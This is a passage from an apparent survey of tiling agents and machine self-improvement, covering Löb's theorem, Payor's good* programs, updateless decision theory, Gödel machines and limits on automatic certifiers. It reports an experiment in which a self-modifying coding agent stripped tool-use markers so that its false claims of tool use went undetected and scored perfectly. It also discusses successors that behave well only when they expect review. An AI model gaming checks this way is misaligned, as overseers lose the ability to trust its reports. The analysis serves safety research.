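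A seed using U₀ can approve a successor that uses U₁, including one with new ways of finding proofs. But the seed would reject a successor that uses ZF, because the seed can prove, wrongly, that ZF is inconsistent.

### Trust limited by an unknown number

Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every agent use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to T, standing for a whole number whose value nobody specifies, and one axiom for every formula A(x):

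If κ > 0 and this theory proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

The seed trusts the theory's proofs, but κ falls by 1 each time it trusts one. Unlike the chain, the theory is sound if T is. The axiom is trivially true when κ is 0, so every theorem holds for κ = 0. That makes the axiom true for κ = 1, and the same reasoning extends to every whole number.

To use this, the seed needs a goal that can be divided into periods of time. Suppose it acts only after proving that there will be no explosion during the next κ minutes, and it considers spending one minute on activating a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will act only after proving that there will be no explosion during the κ minutes that follow. If κ is above 0, the seed can conclude that the first κ − 1 of those minutes will be safe. Together with the minute spent on activation, that makes the κ safe minutes its rule requires.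 If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and since the theorems hold for every value of κ, there will never be an explosion.

A task with a deadline also fits, if the agent acts on proofs of "if κ is greater than the number of days left, the task will get done on time". A task without a deadline, such as the button problem, doesn't fit. The agent can't rule out that κ is 0, so it can't trust tomorrow's agent, and it presses the button on the first day. That is the right result, but for the same reason the agent couldn't leave an open-ended job to a successor that would do it better.

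The successor can search for proofs in new ways, but it cannot add axioms, because the seed trusts only what the shared theory proves.

### Acting on what is assertible

Another approach changes what permits an agent to act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement A, which would permit some action. Because of Löb's theorem, the machine can't act on the report and has to check every line of the proof itself, although it knows what the result will be.

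Even if a proof of "the theory proves A" also permitted the action, the machine would not have permission if it proved "either A is true or the theory proves A" but neither part separately.

Weaver's solution adds a predicate, □, where □A means that A is assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The axioms let the theory infer □A from A, but not A from □A. They also let it infer "□A or □B" from □(A or B), and vice versa. The enlarged theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which would apply only if the theory could also infer A from □A.

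The machine then follows a new rule: □A ("the theory proves A") permits whatever A permits. If the machine proves "A or □A", it can infer □A in both cases, so it may act.

Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. This makes it less risky for the agent to act on □A when it can't infer A. Consistency would not be enough. PA plus the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction" is consistent, but enlarging it gives a theory that proves 0 = 1 is assertible, which would permit any action. When it reasons about assertibility, the agent also has to give up the rule that every statement is either true or false.

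This deals with an assistant that only proves theorems. A successor that also acts is harder, because the seed has to approve all the successor's later judgements in advance. Weaver adds an endless list of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each 1 greater than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₁, which is written by putting □ in front of the goal κ₁ times. Its successor needs degree κ₂, and so on. No actual whole numbers can decrease forever, but any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms about this list, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies those.

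Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard, and he thinks the two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft are too. He suspects that the problem, as usually posed, has no standard solution. His version also allows procrastination, because each agent can meet its requirement by activating the next one.

Weaver also mentions a simpler option: let the successor think but not act. This removes much of the danger and is attractive when the successor is meant to help with philosophy. But the box rule only covers advice that comes with a proof in the shared theory. All of Weaver's agents reason in the same formal system, so a successor can use new search methods but not new axioms.

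### A proof that there will be a proof

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) presents a design simple enough to work through completely. A program X is either offered chocolate or shown the code of another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. We want X to take the chocolate and to accept a wide range of successors, but every successor down the line must take the chocolate too.

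A program X is good if, in every finite sequence of programs that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate. Equivalently, X is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y if and only if T proves "Y is good".

Does Bot accept a copy of itself? For that, T would have to prove that Bot is good, which means proving this:

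For every Y, if T proves "Y is good", then Y is good.

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate, so that T proves Y is not good. The statement then amounts to "T does not prove a contradiction". By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T can't prove that, so Bot rejects its own copy.

Payor changes the definition. Call X good* if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, T proves "Y is good*". The definition mentions itself, but only inside a claim about what T proves, and Gödel's diagonal lemma allows that. The new program, Bot*, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly if T proves "Y is good*". Now T can reason as follows:

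1. By definition, Bot* is good* if it takes the chocolate and T proves "Y is good*" for every Y that Bot* accepts.
2. Bot* takes the chocolate, as its code shows.
3. If Bot* accepts Y, then T proves "Y is good*", because that is the condition in its code for accepting Y.
4. So Bot* is good*.

This is a proof in T, so Bot* accepts its copy. The proof does not use the claim that whatever T proves is true. Bot could not show that its successors would be good, but Bot* only has to show that there will be a proof for every successor it accepts, and its code guarantees that.

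A good* program is what we wanted only if T is sound. In any line of programs that starts with a good* program, the first takes the chocolate, and T proves that the next one is good*. If T is sound, the next one really is good*, so it takes the chocolate too, and so on down the line. Bot* never asserts that T is sound, so the builders have to trust T themselves.

Löb's theorem implies that all solutions to the self-referring definition are provably equivalent, so agents built on different solutions need not distrust each other for that reason. A commenter had objected that they would, but withdrew the objection because of this result.

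Bot* accepts every program that Bot would accept, and it accepts Bot itself. But it rejects Payor's example of a program that accepts Y after finding a proof that a proof of "Y is good*" exists. To approve this program, T would have to show that whenever it proves that a proof exists, one does, so Löb's theorem is again an obstacle. Payor calls the design brittle and notes that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

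The design allows more new methods than this example suggests. T must prove that a successor takes the chocolate and that it accepts a program only when T has a proof that the program is good*. A successor that guesses proofs with a neural network passes if it checks its guesses in T before accepting any program. If T is PA, even a successor that reasons in ACA₀ passes, because PA can prove that every theorem of ACA₀ about numbers is also a theorem of PA. A successor that reasons in ZF does not pass, because it might accept a program based on a theorem that PA can't prove.

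The trick also fails if we replace the chocolate with the button. Call X good* if it either presses the button or accepts a successor Y such that T proves "Y is good*". Consider Idler, a program that never presses the button and hands over to a copy of itself every day. Idler is good* exactly if T proves "Idler is good*". So T proves that if "Idler is good*" is provable in T, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that Idler is good*, even though the button is never pressed. The design therefore suits requirements that every successor must meet, such as never manipulating anyone, but not a requirement that some successor eventually makes philosophical progress.

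### Stating consistency in another form

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency if we state consistency properly. Gödel's theorem concerns a single sentence, "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov reads consistency as an endless list of claims, one for each derivation, that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. He gives a recipe that turns any derivation into a proof of the claim about it. The proof uses a definition of truth that covers formulas up to the complexity of those in the derivation, and shows that every line is true. PA can define truth for each such level of complexity, though not for all levels at once. PA can also prove that the recipe always works.

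PA's proof of "for every number, PA proves that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1" means little by itself. Weaver repeats an argument, which he credits to Feferman, that every theory of this kind proves the same about itself. If a number does not code such a proof, the theory can verify that by checking. If it does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, so even an inconsistent theory proves this statement about itself. Artemov's recipe is more informative because it gives a reason why each derivation fails to prove 0 = 1.

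However, this doesn't help the seed in the warehouse much, because the seed could already check any proof that the successor showed it. To hand over the arm, the seed needs a general statement about proofs it has not seen, and PA still cannot derive that statement from the endless list. Payor's design avoids the problem because it does not need the general statement.

### Giving up self-knowledge

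Löb's proof uses the fact that when T proves something, T can prove that it has done so. The corresponding principle for belief is positive introspection, which says that if you believe something, you believe that you believe it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief lead to contradictions when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics without the principle. In one of them, an agent believes a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim. Such an agent can know a claim without knowing that it knows it.

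Without positive introspection, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails. But the logics still assume that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem, and these two principles are enough to produce a contradiction. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know it. Therefore the agent does not know D, which is what D states. This proves D, so the agent must know D after all, because it knows every theorem. This is a version of the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It makes Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge inconsistent for the reflective agents they are meant to describe. The argument does not apply to the rules for belief, because beliefs can be false.

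The proposal has another problem when the agent is a program. If a seed's beliefs are what it has proved in a theory that includes arithmetic, the seed can always check a proof and establish that the proof is valid. The seed's builders cannot remove this ability by choosing different axioms for belief.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A seed that is only 99.9% sure of its own soundness might seem to avoid the whole problem. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how far one can take this. They looked for an assignment P that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P. Their reflection principle is:

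If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

So P gives probability 1 to true statements of its own values to within any margin, but not necessarily to statements of the exact values. A self-referring sentence shows why the margin matters. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, P would give that fact probability 1, and that fact is G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, P would give that fact probability 1, and it contradicts G, so P(G) would be 0. Therefore P(G) is exactly 0.5, but P can't give this fact probability 1, because it gives probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5.

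Christiano and his co-authors proved that such an assignment exists, but no program can compute it. Fallenstein later showed that an agent relying on it can still procrastinate.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, provides probabilities that a program can compute, although far too slowly for practical use. It treats a sentence's probability as its price in a market where simple programs trade sentences, and each sentence pays $1 if it turns out to be true. The prices must prevent any efficient trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains how this relaxes the usual standard of rationality, which is that nobody should be able to offer you a set of bets that is sure to lose you money. A reasoner with limited time cannot meet that standard, because it does not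 know every consequence of its beliefs, but it can still avoid being easy to exploit.

A logical inductor comes to trust its future self. For example, its present probability for a claim, conditional on its later giving that claim a probability of 90%, tends towards 90%. This is close to Skyrms's condition for genuine learning, and here it follows from the absence of profitable trades.

But it holds only in the limit. The early probabilities can be almost anything, and a seed AI has to decide about its successor on some particular day. Payor therefore asks why we should expect the probabilities to be sensible on the safety questions we care about. The theory guarantees only that the errors an adversary could exploit have a finite total over an infinite future.

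Trusting one's future beliefs is also easier than trusting one's future actions. An early tiling result for logical inductors shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that uses one learns to prefer its own choices to those of any efficient program that ignores what the agent is thinking. The proof works only for a fixed number of steps, and the agent has to work out the other program's actions in advance, so the result doesn't cover a successor whose moves the seed can't predict. The agent also gets no feedback about rewrites it never tries.

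The proof also assumes that "I will take some action" is worth as much to the agent as the specific action that looks best. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* shows that a causal decision theorist fails this condition. Suppose the agent chooses heads or tails in a game against a powerful predictor, and wins 1 only if the predictor guesses wrongly. The agent keeps losing and seeing that the other choice would have won. Eventually it values heads and tails at 0.5 each, because it thinks it is equally likely to choose either. But it has also learned that it loses whatever it does, so it values playing at about 0.

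### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Abram Demski, one of the few people still working on tiling, has lost interest in the logical designs. He thinks their solutions look suspicious, that expected utility better describes what agents do, and that probabilistic results will probably be strong enough. He also thinks it is better to prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties and will keep them than to prove that every action is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

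Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A design tiles if its earlier selves trust its later selves. They prove tiling for versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. For example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks you for $10. On tails, she gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, you should keep the $10 after seeing heads. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

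In UDT 1.1, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which gives a response to every situation. It's easy to show that this version tiles if the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves. Any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy without it, so it cannot lead to better results. But the agent needs little trust in its later self, because it has already made all its later decisions, and no realistic agent can decide everything in advance.

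UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, so it has to rely on choices it hasn't made yet, which creates a coordination problem. Suppose you press a red or a green button, forget which, and then choose again, knowing that it is your second turn. You get $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and otherwise nothing. If you think your other self presses red with probability q, red is worth $5q on average and green is worth $10(1 − q). So you press red whenever q is above two-thirds, although you would get more if both of you pressed green. An agent in this position would like to modify its other self.

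The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore needs more assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as giving the same response without the force. |
| Limited self-modification | A modification changes the response to one other situation, and the new response is not itself a modification. |
| Faith in the best choice | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later response belongs to the best pair of actions" as from the best pair itself. |
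| Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. |
| Self-knowledge | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose. |

Write V(a, b) for the expected utility of doing a now and b later, and consider a modification that looks from outside like a₀ and forces b₀ later. The argument then runs:

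1. By fairness, the modification is worth V(a₀, b₀).
2. This is at most the value of the best pair of actions.
3. By faith in the best choice, the agent can expect at least that much from some ordinary action now, if its later response is whichever one belongs to the best pair.
4. By coordination, that is the response UDT 1.0 will choose, and by self-knowledge the agent is already certain that it will follow UDT 1.0.
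5. So some ordinary action, with no modification, is worth at least as much as the modification.

This improves on the earlier results because the agent trusts its later self by reasoning about how that self chooses. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, since the agent never has to prove that its theory is sound. But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare faith in the best choice to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also describe the limits on self-modification as severe. A seed that replaces itself changes its responses to all situations at once, so this result does not cover it.

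*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the chess assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice falls short by at most ε, it prefers a modification by at most ε, so the argument does not amplify the error. The paper then uses a learning agent whose average error shrinks to zero over time. One version of the result needs conditions on how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other. Another drops these conditions but requires the agent to commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely, in an environment where each combination has a constant average reward.

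That is reasonable for an agent that repeatedly faces similar choices. But a seed might hand over control only once, and according to the paper, an agent with only one step can't use the exploration result. A low average error also allows a large error on the one decision that matters.

The theorem also assumes that the agent and its modified self share one system of probabilities. If the successor formed its own, the proof that the agent has no reason to modify itself would need rewriting, and the paper leaves this case open. Demski has worked on a related idea, communication between agents. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace it to Garrabrant's suggestion that communication between copies of an updateless agent could improve the theorems.

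These results let a seed trust a later self that has thought longer, seen more and reached conclusions the seed could not predict, which is more than a copy in the ordinary sense. But the later self must choose by the same rule and judge its policies by the same starting probabilities. The theorems give the seed no reason to approve a successor that chooses differently because it starts from different probabilities, even if those probabilities are better. Starting probabilities are a particular problem for an agent still working out the consequences of its beliefs. Demski and colleagues call the early beliefs of a logical inductor terrible, and an updateless agent that used them as its starting probabilities would keep acting on commitments it would have made before thinking about anything.

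*Coherent Care*, a later essay by Demski, accepts that having to supply these probabilities is a drawback of UDT. The problem is worse when agents don't share an ontology, as with the seed whose goal refers to atoms and the successor that has adopted quantum physics. The seed has probabilities only for the possibilities it can describe, so it has none for the successor's new ones. Demski suggests making the starting probabilities part of the agent's state, so that they could change as it learns. A tiling theorem for such an agent would have to specify which changes the seed should accept.

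## Can an automatic check accept every real improvement and nothing else?

A seed AI that can think of many ways to rewrite itself needs a way to choose among them. A certifier is a procedure that takes a program and a proposed replacement, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the change. It is sound if every change it accepts is a real improvement, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, because a certifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

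### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a sound check is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. It runs two programs in parallel. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the environment and may perform poorly at first. The other searches for rewrites of the machine's code and for proofs that those rewrites are worth making. The machine can rewrite any part of this software, including the proof searcher.

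The builders supply axioms that describe:

- what each instruction does to the machine's memory
- the machine's own initial code
- whatever the builders know about the environment, including probabilities
- the rewards, the costs and the utility function u that the machine should maximise

The searcher can add to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what it finds in the machine's memory, so it never writes an invalid step. The machine makes a rewrite only after proving a statement of this form:

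u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

The right-hand side is the value of waiting, which accounts for every rewrite the searcher would find later. If another hour of searching would turn up something much better, the machine cannot prove the inequality for the rewrite it has now. Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. He calls this global optimality, though it is relative to what this searcher could find and prove from these axioms.

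The axioms have to be true as well as consistent. A consistent theory can include a false axiom about the environment, and the machine could use that axiom to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber adds that a proof of the inequality also covers all later rewrites, because they are among the consequences of making this one. That is correct, but it makes the proof harder to find. For example, he suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small downside. But a faster searcher mainly finds later rewrites sooner, so the machine would have to show that those rewrites will be good. The natural argument is that they will be improvements because the machine will have proved that they are, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument.

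The machine may even replace its utility function, but only with one that is provably better by the old function. If the old function gives no weight to the suffering of pigs, the new one will give it weight only if that serves the machine's other goals. If the builders want the machine to become a better philosopher, they have to express philosophical competence in the utility function u.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. This does not worry him, because he thinks people could not do much in such cases either. But people often adopt a change because it worked when they tried it, without being able to prove anything about it.

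### A program that is good if rejected

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no certifier can accept every improvement, including those the Gödel machine ignores, and nothing else. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. A change is an improvement if it raises the score.

Suppose someone offers us a certifier that is supposed to be both sound and complete. Let P be a program that outputs 0, so that it scores 0. We then write a program Q that does the following:

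1. Q obtains a copy of its own code.
2. Q runs the certifier on the proposal to replace P with Q.
3. If the certifier accepts, Q outputs 0. If the certifier rejects, Q outputs 1.

A theorem of Stephen Kleene's makes the first step possible by letting us write programs that refer to their own code. The certifier always halts, so it must either accept or reject Q. If it accepts Q, then Q scores 0, and the certifier has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If it rejects Q, then Q scores 1, and the certifier has rejected a real improvement.

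The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. For example, we could write Q to act as an excellent philosopher if the certifier rejects it and a terrible one if the certifier accepts it. So even with a perfect definition of philosophical competence, we could not build a certifier that is always right.

This is close to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Outputs 1 on input 0" is such a property, and so is "is an improvement on P". The theorem doesn't cover "is under 1,000 characters long", which depends on the program's text and is easy to check. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that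 their first theorem is nearly a restatement of Rice's and that their methods are classical. An advantage of their proof is that it produces a specific program on which the certifier fails, and they use the same trick where Rice's theorem does not apply.

### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

A seed needs only one good successor, so it doesn't have to judge every program. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher, which receives P and the code of a program that generates a list of proposals. The searcher must return an improvement whenever the list contains one, and must never return a proposal that isn't an improvement.

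This is also impossible. Suppose the list is a new program Q followed by endless copies of P. Q runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks Q and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks Q, then Q is not an improvement. If it picks P or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness does not help either. Suppose a certifier tosses coins and judges each proposal correctly with probability at least two-thirds. If it halts however the coins fall, it can use only finitely many sequences of tosses on each proposal. An ordinary program could try them all, compute the probability of acceptance, and accept if that is at least one-half. This program would be right about every proposal, but no such certifier can exist.

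Keeping the certifier's code secret makes it harder to write Q on purpose, but Q still exists. A system that proposes changes can also learn from past verdicts to predict future ones. A certifier that remembers earlier proposals has the same problem, because for each state of its memory there is some program it gets wrong.

### What a proof-demanding check misses

A certifier that requires a proof in a sound theory never accepts a bad change, so it must reject some good ones. Suppose it requires proofs in ZF. Let P be a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and outputs 1 if it finds one, and let Q be a program that just outputs 1. If ZF is consistent, P runs forever and scores 0, so replacing P with Q is an improvement. But a proof in ZF that Q is better would also give a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The certifier therefore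 rejects Q, although almost every mathematician would expect Q to be better.

A stronger theory would allow this change but miss others. Moser and colleagues point out that every certifier of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. If one missed only finitely many, a program could list every improvement by generating all the proofs the certifier would accept and adding the missing cases. We could then find out whether any given program outputs 1 on input 0 by running it while watching the list for the proposal to replace it with "output 1". Eventually, either the program would output 1 or the proposal would appear, so we would always get an answer. Rice's theorem rules out such a method.

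Some of this loss comes from requiring proof that a change makes things better. Schmidhuber also describes a version of the Gödel machine that rewrites itself after proving that the change will not make things worse. A certifier with that rule could accept Q, since no program scores more than 1. With this score, it need not miss any improvement, because whenever a new program outputs 1, its run proves that it does. But it would also accept some changes that make no difference.

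The relaxed rule is less useful when a good score depends on everything a program will ever do. Suppose a program scores 1 if it never manipulates anyone, and a successor searches for a contradiction in ZF and will start manipulating people only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the successor will never manipulate anyone, so it is better than a program that manipulates people now, but ZF cannot prove that it is safe.

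### Guarantees within fixed limits

Moser and colleagues show that a searcher can meet both requirements if the scoring and the search have fixed limits. The score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals and spends a fixed time generating each one. It runs each program for up to T steps and returns the first that scores higher than P. If an improvement exists within these limits, the searcher will find one.

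Programs like Q are no longer a problem. To do the opposite of what the searcher predicts, Q would have to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps, so Q would run out of time and score 0.

But this guarantee concerns the measured score, and repeated improvements in that score can make a system steadily worse. Suppose a test has ten tasks with a time limit on each. The original program solves all ten, but always just after the limit. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly and give up on another task altogether:

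| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update passes the test but lowers the number of tasks the program can solve. The same fault in the test makes every step a bad one, so this differs from the compounding of small independent risks. Nothing in the example refers to itself or tries to fool anyone.

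Philosophy seems especially vulnerable to this problem because careful philosophical reasoning is slow. If a test allowed an hour per question, a seed AI could raise its score by answering easy questions faster while losing the ability to make progress on a hard question over a year.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit. In the example, a slightly longer limit would give the original program a score of 10 and the last one 5, revealing the loss. But a longer test still misses losses that appear only beyond its own limit. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system that proposes changes adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

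### How much does this matter to a seed?

A seed writes its own successor, so it can restrict itself to designs it knows how to analyse. No procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but people can prove their own sorting programs correct because they write them in a way that makes a proof possible. A seed could likewise use a restricted programming language in which every program halts and none can run the certifier. This is probably the best reply to the theorems, but the restriction might exclude the successors the seed most needs. Nobody yet understands how philosophical reasoning works, so nobody knows whether a good philosopher could be written in such a language.

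Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine has a limited lifetime and encounters a limited number of events. One could in principle check such a machine case by case, but there are far too many cases, so the seed still needs a proof. Whether it can find one depends on the design.

The theorems also concern the worst case. They show that every certifier makes at least one mistake, which may involve a program that nobody would ever propose. Moser and colleagues say explicitly that useful checks and self-improvement both remain possible. A certifier that was wrong about one proposal in a trillion could be extremely valuable. But relying on that error rate would be risky if the seed searches for proposals that the certifier will accept, because such a search can find the certifier's mistakes.

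The theorems do not cover a check that consults a human, because they apply only to procedures that a program can carry out. This doesn't show that a human would do better. A successor that can roughly predict what a reviewer will approve can choose to behave well only when it expects a review. The reviewer may also be no better at philosophy than the seed.

### Systems that accept changes on test results

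Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical self-improving systems have given up proof for test results, and that they depend on benchmarks from outside. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built and described in a paper of that name. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and some code that gives the model tools and instructions. Each round has four steps:

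1. The system picks a version of the agent from its archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring.
2. That version reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new version takes a coding test, which starts with 10 tasks and continues with more if it does well enough.
4. The system adds the new version to the archive if it can still edit code.

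So the archive accepts almost any change that leaves a working agent, and a version's test scores determine how likely it is to produce new versions. The best version on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real Python software, had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A check that accepted only higher scores would have discarded both.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the system raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50%. The improved code also did better than the original with a newer language model, solving 59.5% of the tasks compared with 19%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the version that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% and the original scored 14.2%.

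In a separate experiment, the same team tried to stop the language model from falsely claiming to have used tools. Their scoring program looked for special markers that the agent's code added whenever it used a tool. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the false claims undetected, even though the scoring program was hidden from the agents. The team found that this kind of cheating was more common when the scoring program was visible. This fits the point that secrecy makes a check harder to exploit but does not make the check sound.

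The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses which version to extend based on how well that version's descendants have done. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The actual system can only estimate this value from test results.

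In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its changes on comparisons between one agent's attempts at several tasks or between two agents' attempts at the same task. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves the evaluators along with the agents they judge.

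The table gives some of their coding results. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects two of these, both on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. The systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which design is best.

| System | Coding results |
|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench: from 20.0% to 50.0%. Polyglot: from 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench subset: 56.7% |
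| Hyperagents | Polyglot: from 8.4% to 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench subset: 78.3%. Polyglot: from 50.8% to 93.3% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | DeepSWE, a test of longer engineering tasks: 82.1%, against 75.0% with a fixed evaluator |

### Abilities that have no benchmark

These scores are good evidence that systems can get much better at programming without proving anything in advance. They can also show that a gain in one tested ability carries over to another, but not that it carries over to an ability nobody knows how to test. Even within coding, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had to assume that a system with better benchmark scores is also better at improving itself. That is plausible because rewriting one's own code is a coding task, but this reason does not apply to writing philosophy.

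Some later experiments moved into subjects where quality is harder to judge. In *Hyperagents*, one task was to read a research paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. The agents' score rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a hand-designed system. The starting score was 0% only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. *Hyperagents* notes that the task tests agreement with human decisions and does not test whether an agent can write a good review.

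Iacob and colleagues had agents write papers. No benchmark can score a new paper directly, so AI reviewers scored the papers, and a new reviewer replaced an old one only if it did better against a fixed set of human decisions. In some runs, the new reviewer also had to reject AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. No human reviewer saw the resulting papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of them, compared with 21.8% of papers from a system with a fixed reviewer.

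Their results on mathematical proofs show that the choice of judge can change which system scores higher. A panel of three AI graders gave the improved system an average of 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a system designed by hand. But the improved system earned full marks less often, 48.3% of the time against 55.0%. Without the grader from Iacob and colleagues' own system, the improved system averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed one 4.08. All these differences are within the margins of error, so it is unclear which system is better.

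One could apply the same method to philosophy and choose evaluators by how well they match the judgements of human philosophers. This would probably help weed out poor evaluators, but it stops working once an evaluator is better than the people it has to match. Suppose that philosophers have labelled 1,000 arguments as good or bad, and that 100 of the labels are wrong. An evaluator that was right about every argument would match only 900 of the labels. One that had learned to copy the philosophers, including their mistakes, could match all 1,000, and the method would choose it.

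## How far do proof checkers extend a weak seed's reach?

In mathematics, people can reliably judge the work of a system better than they are, because they can check proofs they could never have found. A checker goes through a proof line by line, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. Finding a proof can be much harder. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, and nobody knows a method that always finds a valid proof among them in a reasonable time.

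A proof checker gives a seed AI another way to use a stronger reasoner. The Löbian obstacle applies only to proofs that the seed hasn't seen, so the seed can avoid it by requiring a proof of each of the successor's assertions and trusting only its own checker.

### Trusting a small program instead of a large one

Many proof checkers have a trusted kernel, the small part whose correctness everything else relies on. Robin Milner and colleagues developed the design in the 1970s for the Edinburgh LCF system. Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) describes the pattern as an untrusted program that produces evidence and a small trusted checker that validates it.

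In Edinburgh LCF, theorems are a data type that only a few functions in the kernel can create. One takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns "B". Users can write search programs of any complexity, but those programs can get a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. In Lean, the search program writes out a complete proof, and the kernel checks it afterwards.

The kernel applies the same rules whoever found the proof, so a bad prover can waste time but can't get a false theorem past a correct kernel. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system that translates cryptographic software from the programming language Rust into Lean, where two AI provers look for proofs that the code is correct.

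### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 this arrangement let people accept a proof that nobody had read. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

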